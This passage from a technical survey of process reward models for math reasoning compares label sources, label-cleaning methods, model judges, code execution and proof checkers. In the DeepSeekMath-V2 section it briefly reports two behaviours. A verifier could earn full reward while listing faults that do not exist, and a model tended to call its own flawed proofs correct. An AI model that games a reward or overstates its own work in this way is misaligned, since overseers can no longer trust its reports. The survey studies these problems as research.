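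Zhang and colleagues compared four PRMs on best-of-8 accuracy and on their ability to spot the flawed solutions with right answers in ProcessBench.

| Source of the PRM's step labels | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) | Flawed right-answer solutions detected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (*Math-Shepherd* data) | 64.3 | 3.8 |
| Rollouts (the team's own data) | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| A language model as judge | 65.3 | 26.2 |
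| People (PRM800K) | 64.9 | 38.2 |

The best-of-8 scores differ by 1.6 points and the detection rates by more than 34 points. A developer who saw only the first column would choose the second PRM, which misses nearly four out of five of these flawed solutions. The two trends are opposite, as Zhang and colleagues describe them, only in the last three rows, because the *Math-Shepherd* data came last on both measures. None of the four PRMs did better than taking the most common of the eight answers, which was right 66.2% of the time.

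The team also looked at where PRMs put their lowest step score, which largely determines the score of a whole solution. Four of the eleven PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of the chosen solutions: EurusPRM-Stage1 (54.6%), EurusPRM-Stage2 (52.9%), Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B (44.5%) and Skywork-PRM-7B (42.2%). If the lowest score were equally likely to fall on any step, the figure would be 20% for a five-step solution and 10% for a ten-step one. The final step usually contains the answer, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that these PRMs have become more like outcome reward models.

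A PRM can have a low share on the final step and still check the reasoning poorly. The PRM that the team trained on *Math-Shepherd* data had one of the lowest shares, 9.8%, but detected only 3.8% of the flawed solutions.

### Tests of error detection

Benchmarks with step labels measure error detection directly. To build *PRMBENCH* (2025), Song, Su and colleagues took correct solutions from PRM800K and had GPT-4o plant errors in them. They checked a tenth of the cases by hand and found more than 92% of the changes correct. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels, with test cases in nine categories, such as contradictions between steps, missing conditions and circular reasoning. The best model scored 68.8, compared with 83.8 for people. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 overall but only 50.4 on redundant steps, which are unnecessary but not false. For problems with images, VisualProcessBench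 has 26,950 human step labels on 2,866 solutions, according to *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026).

Flawed solutions with right answers are especially hard to detect. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions and, without changing the answers, deleted or shuffled steps, dropped a premise from the problem or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models graded the results, with detection rates from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5, although each model solved at least 94.7% of the original problems. Members of the public detected 74.5%, but they graded an easier selection. The models often solved the problem themselves, saw that the answer matched and then overlooked or excused the flaw. PRMs failed in similar ways.

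The reliability of model judges matters for audits because a model is much cheaper than a human marker. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the answer unchanged. Three model judges accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. The later lines still used the right number, so a judge might have treated the change as a typo. Even so, a judge that accepts both versions equally often provides no information about this kind of error.

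Giving the judge the right answer doesn't solve the problem. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight models as judges of the physics solutions, with and without an answer labeled as correct. Having that answer raised the models' detection rate by 30 percentage points for solutions with wrong answers. For the 24 flawed solutions with right answers, the rate fell by about 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

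Model judges can still be useful if people measure their errors first. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the judge that Mang and colleagues used, caught 144 of the 152 flawed solutions by their outcome-trained model, but also flagged 41 of the 251 sound ones. It therefore put the flawed share at 46%, when the human figure was 38%. An auditor who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

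This judge has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, so if it flags 30% of the solutions in a new set, the true share of flawed solutions would be about 18%. This correction assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new solutions, so people need to mark a sample of those too.

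## Cleaning labels that came from the search

An audit estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong, but nobody can read a million steps to find them all, so several teams have tried to clean the labels automatically. Repair detection changes which rollouts count as successes, agreement filtering discards solutions with doubtful labels, and a method called SCAN softens the labels near the point where rollouts begin to fail.

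### Repair detection

In the invented pentagon problem, step C ("Each vertex is an end of three diagonals") gets credit because some rollouts recount and answer 5. Xie and colleagues stop counting such rollouts in the step's favour:

1. The completer runs eight rollouts from each step, and a program checks the final answers.
2. A second language model, the judge, reads each successful rollout and decides whether a later step explicitly corrects the step in question.
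3. If it does, the rollout counts as a failure for that step.
4. The step gets a positive label if at least one success remains.

The team compared the labels with the human marks in PRM800K. The table gives the usual F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall, not the ProcessBench score) for four of the seven completers.

| Completer | Rollouts alone | With a 7B judge | With a 14B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
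| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 0.671 | 0.729 | 0.730 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.521 | 0.685 | 0.709 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.551 | 0.687 | 0.677 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.549 | 0.680 | 0.634 |

Cleaning improved the labels from general-purpose completers more than those from mathematical ones, and the larger judge was not always better. Accuracy rose less than F1. Even after cleaning, between 66.7% and 71.0% of the labels were right, depending on the completer and the judge.

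Even so, the gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is surprisingly large. Theron found words of doubt or correction in only 1.4% of a Qwen2.5-7B model's continuations after an error, which suggests that few contain explicit repairs. The judge may detect corrections that a word search misses, or it may be reacting to the error in the step itself, in which case it is partly acting as a step checker.

In the illustration, the judge has to be very reliable to remove C's credit, because a single missed repair is enough for a positive label. C still gets a positive label 15% of the time if the judge catches nine repairs in ten, and 57% of the time if it catches half, down from 83%. Step B ("A polygon has as many diagonals as sides") keeps its positive label however good the judge is, since its rollouts reach 5 without correcting anything. The valid step A ("Each of the five vertices is an end of two diagonals")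 almost always keeps its positive label too, because it almost always has another success if the judge mistakes an occasional routine check for a correction.

Cleaning the labels takes compute mostly because the judge has to read every successful rollout. Xie and colleagues labeled 128,000 solutions with about a million steps, which means roughly eight million rollouts. They used a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the full dataset.

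### Relabelling with the model's own scores

Repair detection doesn't correct negative labels on valid steps, so Xie and colleagues add a second stage. They train a PRM on the cleaned labels and compare its score for each step with the label. If the two differ by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a valid step on a hard problem may have a label of 0 because all eight rollouts failed. If the PRM scores it 0.8, its new label is 0.8. Xie and colleagues then retrain the PRM and repeat, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1.

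This stage could also correct B. If the training problems include hexagons and heptagons, the same false rule leads to wrong answers there, and the PRM may learn to give it a low score everywhere. A score of 0.3 would then replace B's label of 1. But if a kind of error earns credit in most problems where it occurs, the PRM learns to score it highly, and the label stays high.

Xie and colleagues justify the replacement by arguing that little noise remains after repair detection, so a strong disagreement more likely means a bad label than a bad score. That is hard to square with their own finding that about three labels in ten were still wrong. The relabelling helped all the same, as the ProcessBench F1 of their 7-billion-parameter PRMs shows:

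| Training labels | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts alone | 48.7 | 32.5 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 30.4 |
| After repair detection | 67.6 | 52.1 | 28.8 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
| After relabelling as well | 77.9 | 64.6 | 44.1 | 42.8 | 57.4 |

The accuracies listed for the middle PRM imply an average nearer 47, which doesn't change the order. Each stage added about 13 points. The final PRM still located the first error in only 32.9% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions.

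In one of their examples, a solution breaks 10101 into 3 × 7 × 481 and treats 481 as prime, although it is 13 × 37. The PRM trained on uncleaned labels gave this step 88.9 out of 100. Repair detection lowered the score to 42.6, and relabelling lowered it to 35.8.

### Labels from rollouts, a judge and people

A developer can also have a model judge the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 solutions twice, once with rollouts and once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. Their prompt tells the judge to check each paragraph in order, recalculating where necessary, and stop at the first error. They trained one PRM on each set of labels and a third on the human labels in PRM800K. The PRM trained on human labels was the best at detecting solutions that reach the right answer through flawed steps, followed by the one trained on the judge's labels and then the one trained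 on rollout labels. The table gives each PRM's F1 score on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data, even though they covered only MATH problems. Rollout labels were the best of the three on GSM8K and by far the worst on olympiad problems.

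The PRMs also failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on rollouts accepted only 41.3% of the sound solutions, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted 97.1%. Rollouts from valid steps often fail on hard problems, so the first PRM probably learned to mark valid steps as wrong. The judge's PRM was instead weak on flawed solutions, locating the error in only 24.7% of them, though the rollout PRM did even worse, at 12.7%. Since rollouts and the judge tend to make different mistakes, a developer might expect the labels they agree on to be more reliable.

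### Agreement filtering

Zhang and colleagues tested this by keeping a solution only if rollouts and the judge gave the same first wrong step, or if neither method showed an error. With rollouts, they counted a step as the first error if it was the earliest one from which all eight rollouts failed, the rule that did best in their threshold test.

About 40% of the 860,000 solutions survived the filter. A PRM trained on them reached an F1 of 46.3, compared with 40.1 for the unfiltered rollout labels. But the judge's labels alone gave 46.5, so the rollouts added no measurable benefit in this experiment. Filtering reduces the compute needed for training, because the PRM learns from fewer solutions, but labelling takes more compute because the developer has to produce both kinds of label for every solution before discarding most of them.

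The evidence for the filter is stronger in a larger run. Filtering 3 million examples left about half of them and raised the F1 of a PRM trained on hard labels from 40.2 to 66.5. Going from 860,000 to 3 million unfiltered examples had barely changed F1, while going from 350,000 to 1.5 million filtered examples raised it by 20 points. Extra data seems to help much more once the labels are reasonably clean, though the two datasets may also differ in other ways.

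The PRM from the larger run also outscored its judge, which got 61.2 on ProcessBench. A PRM that only imitated the judge would be unlikely to outscore it, so the rollouts probably contributed something. The team doesn't report results for a PRM trained on the judge's labels for all 3 million examples, which would settle the question.

Soft labels gained much less from the same filter, with F1 rising from 40.2 to 49.3. The filter compares only the position of the first error, which depends on where the success rate reaches zero. It doesn't check the fractions on earlier steps, so A passes with a soft label of about 0.6, and a valid step on a hard problem may pass with 1/8, close to the 0 given to a real error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that label errors were so common before filtering that they hid this disadvantage.

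### What the filter does with the pentagon steps

Suppose the judge correctly labels B as false. Nearly all the rollouts from B succeed, so the judge's label conflicts with the rollout results and the developer discards the solution. B then no longer trains the PRM to accept the rule, but it doesn't train the PRM to reject the rule either, because the filter can keep B as a negative example only if all eight rollouts fail, which almost never happens.

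C has a better chance of becoming a negative example. There is about a 17% chance that all eight of its rollouts fail. If they do and the judge also rejects C, the solution stays in the data with C as the first error. If any rollout succeeds, the judge's rejection of C removes the solution.

If the judge accepts B, its verdict matches the search's label, so the solution stays in the data and B keeps its positive label. The filter can even raise the share of solutions that rely on B. Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions rely on B and the filter keeps 400. If the judge misses B half the time, 25 of the 50 survive, and their share rises from 5% to 6.25%. Because the filter keeps 40% of all solutions, the share falls only if the judge catches more than 60% of these errors. On the hardest part of ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct located the first error in only 36.6% of flawed solutions.

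The finished PRMs do better on such cases than this might suggest. In the 521 ProcessBench solutions with right answers and flawed reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter PRM that the Qwen team released after filtering located the error about 56% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter one about 66%, compared with about 33% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. A PRM can evidently learn to recognise errors from wrong-answer solutions and find similar ones in right-answer solutions, though the smaller Qwen model still missed more than two in five.

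### SCAN

Ding and colleagues wanted to clean rollout labels without using a stronger model as judge. They started from their study of where rollouts misplace the first error. For each problem, they measured the completer's self-confidence, the fraction of solutions it gets right from scratch. They called values up to 0.25 low and values of 0.75 or above high.

The labels that placed the error too early were mostly on low-confidence problems. On high-confidence problems, the wrong labels mostly placed the error too late, and they became rarer with distance from the true error.

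SCAN uses these findings in three ways.

The completer writes 64 or 128 solutions to each of 7,500 MATH training problems, and the developer keeps the problems on which the completer's self-confidence is high. For each solution with a wrong answer, the developer runs eight rollouts from each step in order, stopping at the first step from which all eight fail. Solutions with right answers get no rollouts, and all their steps count as correct.

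**Adjusting for the completer.** A success rate of 0.6 after a step is a bad sign if the completer solves the problem 95% of the time from scratch, but not if it solves it 60% of the time. SCAN therefore divides the soft label by the self-confidence:

adjusted label = min(soft label / self-confidence, 1).

**Allowing for late placement.** The adjusted label applies only to the predicted error, where it is 0, and to the two steps before it. Earlier steps keep their hard labels. A tolerance of zero steps would reduce the method to hard labels, and a tolerance as long as the solution would apply adjusted soft labels throughout. Ding and colleagues tried several tolerances and found that two steps worked well.

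In the illustration, suppose that half of the completer's solutions open with A and half with B. Its self-confidence is then (0.6 + 0.95)/2, or about 0.78, just enough for the pentagon problem to count as high-confidence. If every solution opened with A, self-confidence would be 0.6 and the problem would not qualify. The false rule thus raises self-confidence enough for the problem to enter the dataset, where the right-answer solutions that use B have every step marked correct.

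SCAN can do more about C. Suppose a rare solution reads "Each vertex is an end of three diagonals", "5 × 3 = 15", "The answer is 15". Its rollouts are certain to fail only from the third line, so C is two steps before the predicted error, and its label averages about 0.2/0.78, or 0.26. If the solution went on for two more lines before its rollouts were certain to fail, C would be outside the tolerance, and its hard label would be positive 83% of the time.

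### How much SCAN improves

On ProcessBench, Ding and colleagues' best PRM scored 59.1, compared with 56.5 for a PRM trained on PRM800K. The base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, scored 19.9 when it judged the solutions without PRM training. Ding and colleagues describe their result as a rise from this score, but the 39.2-point difference includes the effect of training on step labels in general.

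SCAN provides a fairer comparison in a test that combines rollout labels with verdicts from another model, QwQ-32B, in an agreement filter. With 100,000 training examples in each case, F1 was 52.5 without SCAN's cleaning and 60.8 with it. The 8.3-point improvement is still substantial and suggests that the two approaches work well together.

The best PRM's performance also varies by benchmark and error type. It did better than the PRM800K model on GSM8K and MATH but worse on OlympiadBench, where it accepted only 47.8% of sound solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM800K model. In a small check of 60 cases, it handled 15 of 20 calculation errors correctly but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual ones. B is a conceptual error, a type this PRM handles poorly even when the answer is wrong.

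To estimate how many bad labels the method removes, the team applied it to ProcessBench. The share of noisy labels fell from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B as the completer and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Some improvement presumably comes from leaving out difficult problems. The smaller drop for Qwen makes sense because its late placements were concentrated on the problems that SCAN keeps.

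SCAN takes little compute. The full dataset of 197,000 examples took 374.5 GPU-hours, or about two days on one machine with eight GPUs. Ding and colleagues used plain rollouts instead of tree search because each move in a tree depends on earlier results, which makes the search hard to run in parallel. They also save a lot of compute by not checking solutions with correct answers, since a ten-step solution would need 80 rollouts. They list as a limitation that errors in these solutions go undetected.

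Other developers make the same assumption. Han, Buntine and Shareghi (2026), in *Uncertainty-Based Methods for Automated Process Reward Data Construction and Output Aggregation*, sample 32 solutions per problem from each of three models. From each set they pick the two right-answer solutions about which the model was least certain, and mark every step in them as correct. They also cite evidence that models make more errors when they are uncertain. If that holds here, their method is more likely to pick right-answer solutions that contain flawed steps, and it then labels those steps as correct.

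### Which faults each method can remove

| Fault in the labels | Repair detection | Agreement filter | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive label for an error that a later step openly corrects, as with C | Counts the repaired rollouts as failures | Drops the solution if the judge rejects the step | Lowers the label if the step is close to the predicted error |
| Positive label for an error that a later step silently corrects | Misses most cases | Same as above | Same as above |
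| Positive label for an error that nothing corrects, as with B | No effect | Drops the solution if the judge rejects the step | No effect |
| Negative label for a valid step on a hard problem | No effect until the relabelling stage | Drops the solution if the judge accepts the step | Drops most such problems |

Only the agreement filter directly checks whether a step is valid, and catching B depends entirely on that check. If the judge accepts B, a developer could apply all three methods and still train on B as a correct step.

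### Newer methods from 2026

Much of the more recent work improves the estimate of a step's value. Eight rollouts give a rough fraction, and *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) treats the result as a count, so that 2 successes in 8 are weaker evidence than 20 in 80. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) also changes the rule for a negative label. It compares the value after each step with a fixed share of the value at the start of the problem, adding rollouts until the difference is statistically clear. If the difference stays unclear, the step gets no label. The first step with a value clearly below that threshold counts as an error, and labelling stops there.

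In the illustration, the value at the start is about 0.78. If the threshold is half of that, or 0.39, C falls below it and gets a negative label, even though some of its rollouts succeed. A, at 0.6, and B, at 0.95, are both above it. This improves on the usual hard label because more rollouts make C's label more reliable instead of less.

*SPRM* (2026) credits each step with its marginal contribution, an idea from cooperative game theory that measures how much the step adds to the result. It derives the labels from final answers alone, without a judge. B would presumably get credit under this rule too, since adding it raises the chance of a right answer.

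*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) discards the rollout labels and trains on whole solutions. The PRM gives each prefix a probability p of containing an error, and it is trained to make a weighted average of these probabilities match the final result. Each weight is proportional to e^(p/α), so prefixes that look wrong count more, especially when α is small. With α = 1 and probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.45, compared with 0.33 for a plain average. Taking the maximum instead failed in early tests because the PRM gave meaningful scores only to the final prefix.

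This approach treats A more fairly than rollouts do. A appears in many right-answer solutions, so when a solution that opens with A fails, the PRM can learn to attribute the error to the later line that omits the halving. But Jia and colleagues judge a solution by its final answer and assume that a correct solution has only correct steps. Every right-answer solution that relies on B breaks this assumption and trains the PRM to rate B as sound.

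Developers can also avoid uncertain labels by creating the errors themselves. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) uses symbolic verification to build solutions with a known first error. The labels don't depend on whether a completer can recover from a mistake, but the method only works on problems that a symbolic program can check.

*ROSS* (2026) cleans solutions that a model will imitate, rather than PRM labels. A judge selects the parts of a successful rollout that are worth learning from and leaves out false assumptions, errors and abandoned attempts. Its instructions include the warning that a correct final answer "does not validate earlier claims". If a rollout recovers from C, the judge should keep the recount and drop the false start. If the judge recognises B as false, it can keep little of the rollout, because the selected parts have to make sense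 as a complete solution.

Cleaner labels may still not produce a PRM that rejects wrong steps. In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report that the Qwen team's 7B PRM accepts 95.4% of the correct steps in PRMBench but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. They blame an imbalance in the training data. In PRM800K, for example, 73.1% of the steps are correct, although only 14.2% of the solutions are. A PRM trained on each step separately can therefore do fairly well by accepting most steps.

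Their remedy, like rStar-Math's, is to train on pairs of steps that follow the same prefix. They get about 26,000 pairs from human labels and expand these to 220,000 by using a later step of the same solution as the wrong choice. Such a step may be true, but it comes too early to follow from what the model has written so far. The resulting PRM is clearly better but still accepts 47.1% of the wrong steps, and the method starts with human labels that a search can't supply.

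Agrawal and colleagues also give a reason to remove false positives first. Suppose a reward model accepts every sound solution and a fraction α of the unsound ones, and a developer picks an accepted solution from a very large sample. If a fraction p of all solutions are sound, the chance of picking a sound one is

p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.5 and α = 0.4, this is 71%, and sampling more solutions doesn't raise it. If the reward model instead rejects some sound solutions but never accepts an unsound one, a large enough sample will almost certainly contain a sound solution that it accepts.

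The agreement filter remains competitive with these newer methods on ProcessBench. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that its method scored higher than the Qwen team's filtered PRM on MATH, but that the filtered PRM had the best overall score. A PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels scored very low.

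## Checking each step, and where in the search to do it

Instead of cleaning labels after the search, a developer can check the steps directly. The options differ in what a pass proves:

| Checker | What a pass shows | Typical mistake | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | A trained reader found no error | Overlooking a subtle error, or placing it at the wrong step | Up to a quarter of an hour per step |
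| Model judge | A model found no error | Accepting a plausible claim without a proof | A long written analysis of each solution |
| Code execution | The step's program ran | Accepting a false idea that computes without crashing | Very little |
| Proof checker | Every inference follows from the stated definitions and axioms | None in the inferences, but the theorem may be the wrong one | Translating the problem and writing a formal proof |

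### People

Lightman and colleagues built PRM800K from a GPT-4-based model's solutions to MATH problems. A step earned a positive label only if it was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and moved towards the solution, so these human labels partly measure usefulness as well as validity. Before the main phase, labellers had to mark 30 test problems and agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. They saw the final answer but not a reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a particular method. The team collected 1,085,590 labels and kept about 800,000, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

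They mostly chose solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Each of these must contain an error that the PRM had missed, so labelling it adds new information to the training data. In a smaller experiment, selecting solutions this way made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient. But it also meant that few of the labelled solutions ended in a right answer, so the labellers saw few cases where flawed steps led to one.

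To test the PRM, the team had it choose among 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. Its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The team had trained the two reward models on very different sets of solutions, so it also ran a fairer comparison on a small scale. It trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label, using its large PRM in place of human markers.

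Step labels worked best, followed by the large PRM's yes-or-no label for each whole solution, then final-answer matching. The last two methods both give one label per solution, but the large PRM can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The gap between them is therefore good evidence that false credit harms a reward model, although Lightman and colleagues warn that the problem may be worse on MATH than elsewhere.

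### Model judges

A generative verifier, unlike an ordinary process reward model (PRM), writes out its check before giving a verdict. *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, trains one version that only marks each step correct or incorrect and another that writes a rationale before each mark.

A model that writes out its check of each step needs far fewer human labels for training. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) fine-tuned a reasoning model on about 8,000 step labels, or 1% of PRM800K. On ProcessBench, it outscored ordinary PRMs trained on about 100 times as much data. *GenPRM* (2025) has the model write a critique and run code to check a step before judging it. With 23,000 training examples and extra compute at test time, its 7-billion-parameter version outscored Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

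The judges' scores differ much more on harder solutions. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models and PRMs on Hard2Verify, their set of olympiad-level solutions written by leading 2025 models. The scores below are harmonic means of accuracy on correct and incorrect items, as in ProcessBench.

| Judge | Is the whole solution correct? | Is each step correct? | Where is the first error? |
|---|---|---|---|
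| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 64.9 | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 46.9 | 26.4 | 16.4 |

Random guessing on each step would score 50 in the middle column. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which ranks last in the table, was the judge in the Qwen team's agreement filter, so a developer who repeated that experiment with a newer judge could expect much cleaner labels. Every judge in the table was worse at locating the first error than at deciding whether a solution contained one.

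Moving gpt-oss-120B from its lowest reasoning setting to its highest raised its score on individual steps from 61.5 to 74.6. But a majority vote over as many as 16 quick judgments from the smaller gpt-oss-20B was hardly better than a single judgment. This suggests that a judge tends to miss the same errors each time it reads a solution.

The prompt also affects a judge's score. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first "no" as the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8. The same change lowered the weaker Seed-OSS-36B's score from 45.2 to 33.6, so a developer has to test each judge separately. The prompt can also set how strictly a judge grades. One prompt in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the judge to fail a proof for a missing case, an unjustified bound or a theorem whose conditions nobody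 checked. A judge using it would presumably reject many of the solutions that divide by x without ruling out zero, the most common type of flaw in Mang and colleagues' classification.

Judges are weakest on claims that look right but lack support. In one Hard2Verify solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that an equality held at a single point and then treated it as true everywhere. Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step. Step B of the invented pentagon problem ("A polygon has as many diagonals as sides") is a similar mistake, since it extends a fact about pentagons to all polygons.

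A policy may also be a poor judge of its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4. But on most problems, the three models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly, so a judge doesn't necessarily have to be better at math than the policy.

The best 2026 result comes from a small test in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, whose agent checks research-level proofs step by step and confirms each suspected flaw before reporting it. The agent found the fatal flaw in all 10 invalid proofs, while ordinary models missed the flawed statements entirely. It passed 8 of 11 valid proofs. One of the three rejections was arguably fair, because the proof divided by quantities that the stated conditions allow to be zero, although experts usually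 assume they are positive. With only 10 invalid proofs, the agent's true detection rate could be as low as about 70%.

Zhao and colleagues tried to detect errors from a model's internal computation instead of its text. On GSM8K, their method detected errors better than other methods that read the model's internal state. But when they set it to catch 95% of wrong steps, it also flagged about 80% of correct ones. They describe it as a research tool that takes too much compute for routine checking.

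### Running code

In rStar-Math, the policy writes each candidate step as Python code, with the reasoning in a comment. The program appends this code to the code from all earlier steps and runs the result. If the code crashes, the candidate never enters the tree. Guan and colleagues describe the surviving solutions as "step-by-step verified", but running the code only catches steps that fail to execute.

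Running the code removes some errors. Python won't miscalculate 5 × 3, and a step that uses an undefined quantity will fail. But Python ignores comments. In the illustration, the code for step B could set the number of sides to 5 and the number of diagonals to the number of sides, and it would run without an error. The code for step C ("Each vertex is an end of three diagonals") would also run, calculating 5 × 3 / 2 and outputting 7.5 diagonals.

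In one of Guan and colleagues' examples, a model sets up an equation in its first three steps, an approach that would lead to a wrong answer. In the fourth step, it drops the approach and solves the problem in a simpler way. The researchers present this as a sign of self-reflection, but the three misguided steps also pass the code filter, because their code runs, and then receive +1 from the backup.

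Code is a better checker when it tests the claim itself. A short program could list all pairs of non-neighbouring corners for polygons with four to ten sides and compare the counts with step B's rule. The rule would fail on every polygon except the pentagon. A person or model still has to write the right test, and many steps in a proof are claims that no finite list of cases can settle.

### Proof checkers

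In a proof language such as Lean, the user writes both the theorem and its proof in code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the axioms, the definitions and results that it has already checked. (Lean also lets users leave gaps with a placeholder or add axioms of their own, so a developer has to reject proofs that do either.)

Formal proof checking fixes one important problem with outcome-only backup, which is that invalid steps can earn credit. Suppose each edge of the tree is a command in a formal proof, and a leaf counts as a win only if the kernel accepts the whole proof. A path with an invalid inference can't win, so no invalid inference can receive +1. The search is then much more like Go, where the rules keep illegal moves out of the tree. Step B could never be part of a winning path, because the general rule is false and has no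 proof.

A loss gives much less information. A command can validly reduce the goal to a stronger statement that is false, and every path below it will then fail. The step gets a low value because it cannot lead to a proof, even though the inference is sound.

Two problems remain even on winning paths. First, a proof can contain steps it doesn't need, such as the pentagon's angle sum, and these still receive full credit. A developer can find such steps by deleting each step in turn and rerunning the checker.

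Mistranslation is more serious. A translator formalising the pentagon problem might number the corners from 0 to 4 and define a diagonal as an unordered pair of corners that are not neighbours, which gives five diagonals. If the translator forgets the word "unordered", each diagonal counts twice and the theorem "there are 10 diagonals" has a valid proof. If the translator defines the number of diagonals as the number of sides, the kernel will accept a proof that the answer is 5, even though the definition contains step B's mistake. The kernel can't detect either error because it checks only the formal proof, not whether the formal statement matches the original question. It also doesn't check any prose that accompanies the proof, so a model that learns from the prose can still learn step B.

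### Checking proofs in ordinary language

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier for proofs written in prose. It reads a proof, lists any faults and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. To train it, the team collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. The verifier's reward was

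1 − |its score − the expert's score|.

Under this reward, a verifier that gives a bad proof the right score can earn full marks even if the faults it lists don't exist. The team therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the reported faults exist and justify the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. The average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in its scores. But the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them, so the increase may overstate the real improvement.

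The same team trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. Its reward was 0.76 times the verifier's score for the proof plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. A model that writes a worthless proof earns 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its own proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

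For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues searched over whole proofs instead of single steps. They began with 64 proofs and ran 64 checks on each. The model then rewrote the best proofs using the reported faults, for up to 16 rounds or until one proof passed all 64 checks. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

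Repeated checks help most with flaws the verifier detects only occasionally. If each check has a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, and the checks are independent, the flawed proof passes all 64 only 4% of the time. A flaw the verifier never detects gets through every time. Requiring a proof to pass all 64 checks also works only if false alarms are very rare, since a sound proof with a 1% chance of rejection at each check would pass them all only 53% of the time.

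The verifier scores whole proofs, so it is better suited to filtering finished solutions than to labelling steps. To get step labels, a developer would have to match each reported fault to the line where it occurs.

### Checking when a step enters the tree

The earliest point to check a candidate step is at expansion, before it joins the tree. If the checker rejects step B then, the search runs no rollouts from it and produces no solutions that depend on it.

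Early checking takes the most work. With rStar-Math's settings of 16 rollouts, up to 16 steps and eight candidates per step, a search can generate up to 2,048 candidate steps for one problem, but at most 16 finished solutions. Running code on that many steps is easy, but people checking them at 15 minutes each would need 512 hours, about as long as it took to mark all of Hard2Verify.

Mistakes at this stage are also hard to undo. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, and its errors are independent, a sound eight-step solution passes every check only 66% of the time. Another valid candidate can often replace the lost solution on an easy problem, but there may be no other on a hard one.

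Yu, Li and Wang (2025) measured a similar loss in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. They compared beam search with plain sampling by counting the problems for which each method found at least one right answer. Beam search scores all the partial solutions at each step and continues only the best few. The scores came from either a PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data or a value model trained on final answers.

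On GSM8K, search with the PRM beat plain sampling by more than 20 points with one solution per problem. It was behind with 16 solutions and about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH it ended nearly 30 points behind. In 77% to 89% of the failures of search with the value model, depending on the model and benchmark, the search had at least one promising partial solution at some step but discarded all such candidates.

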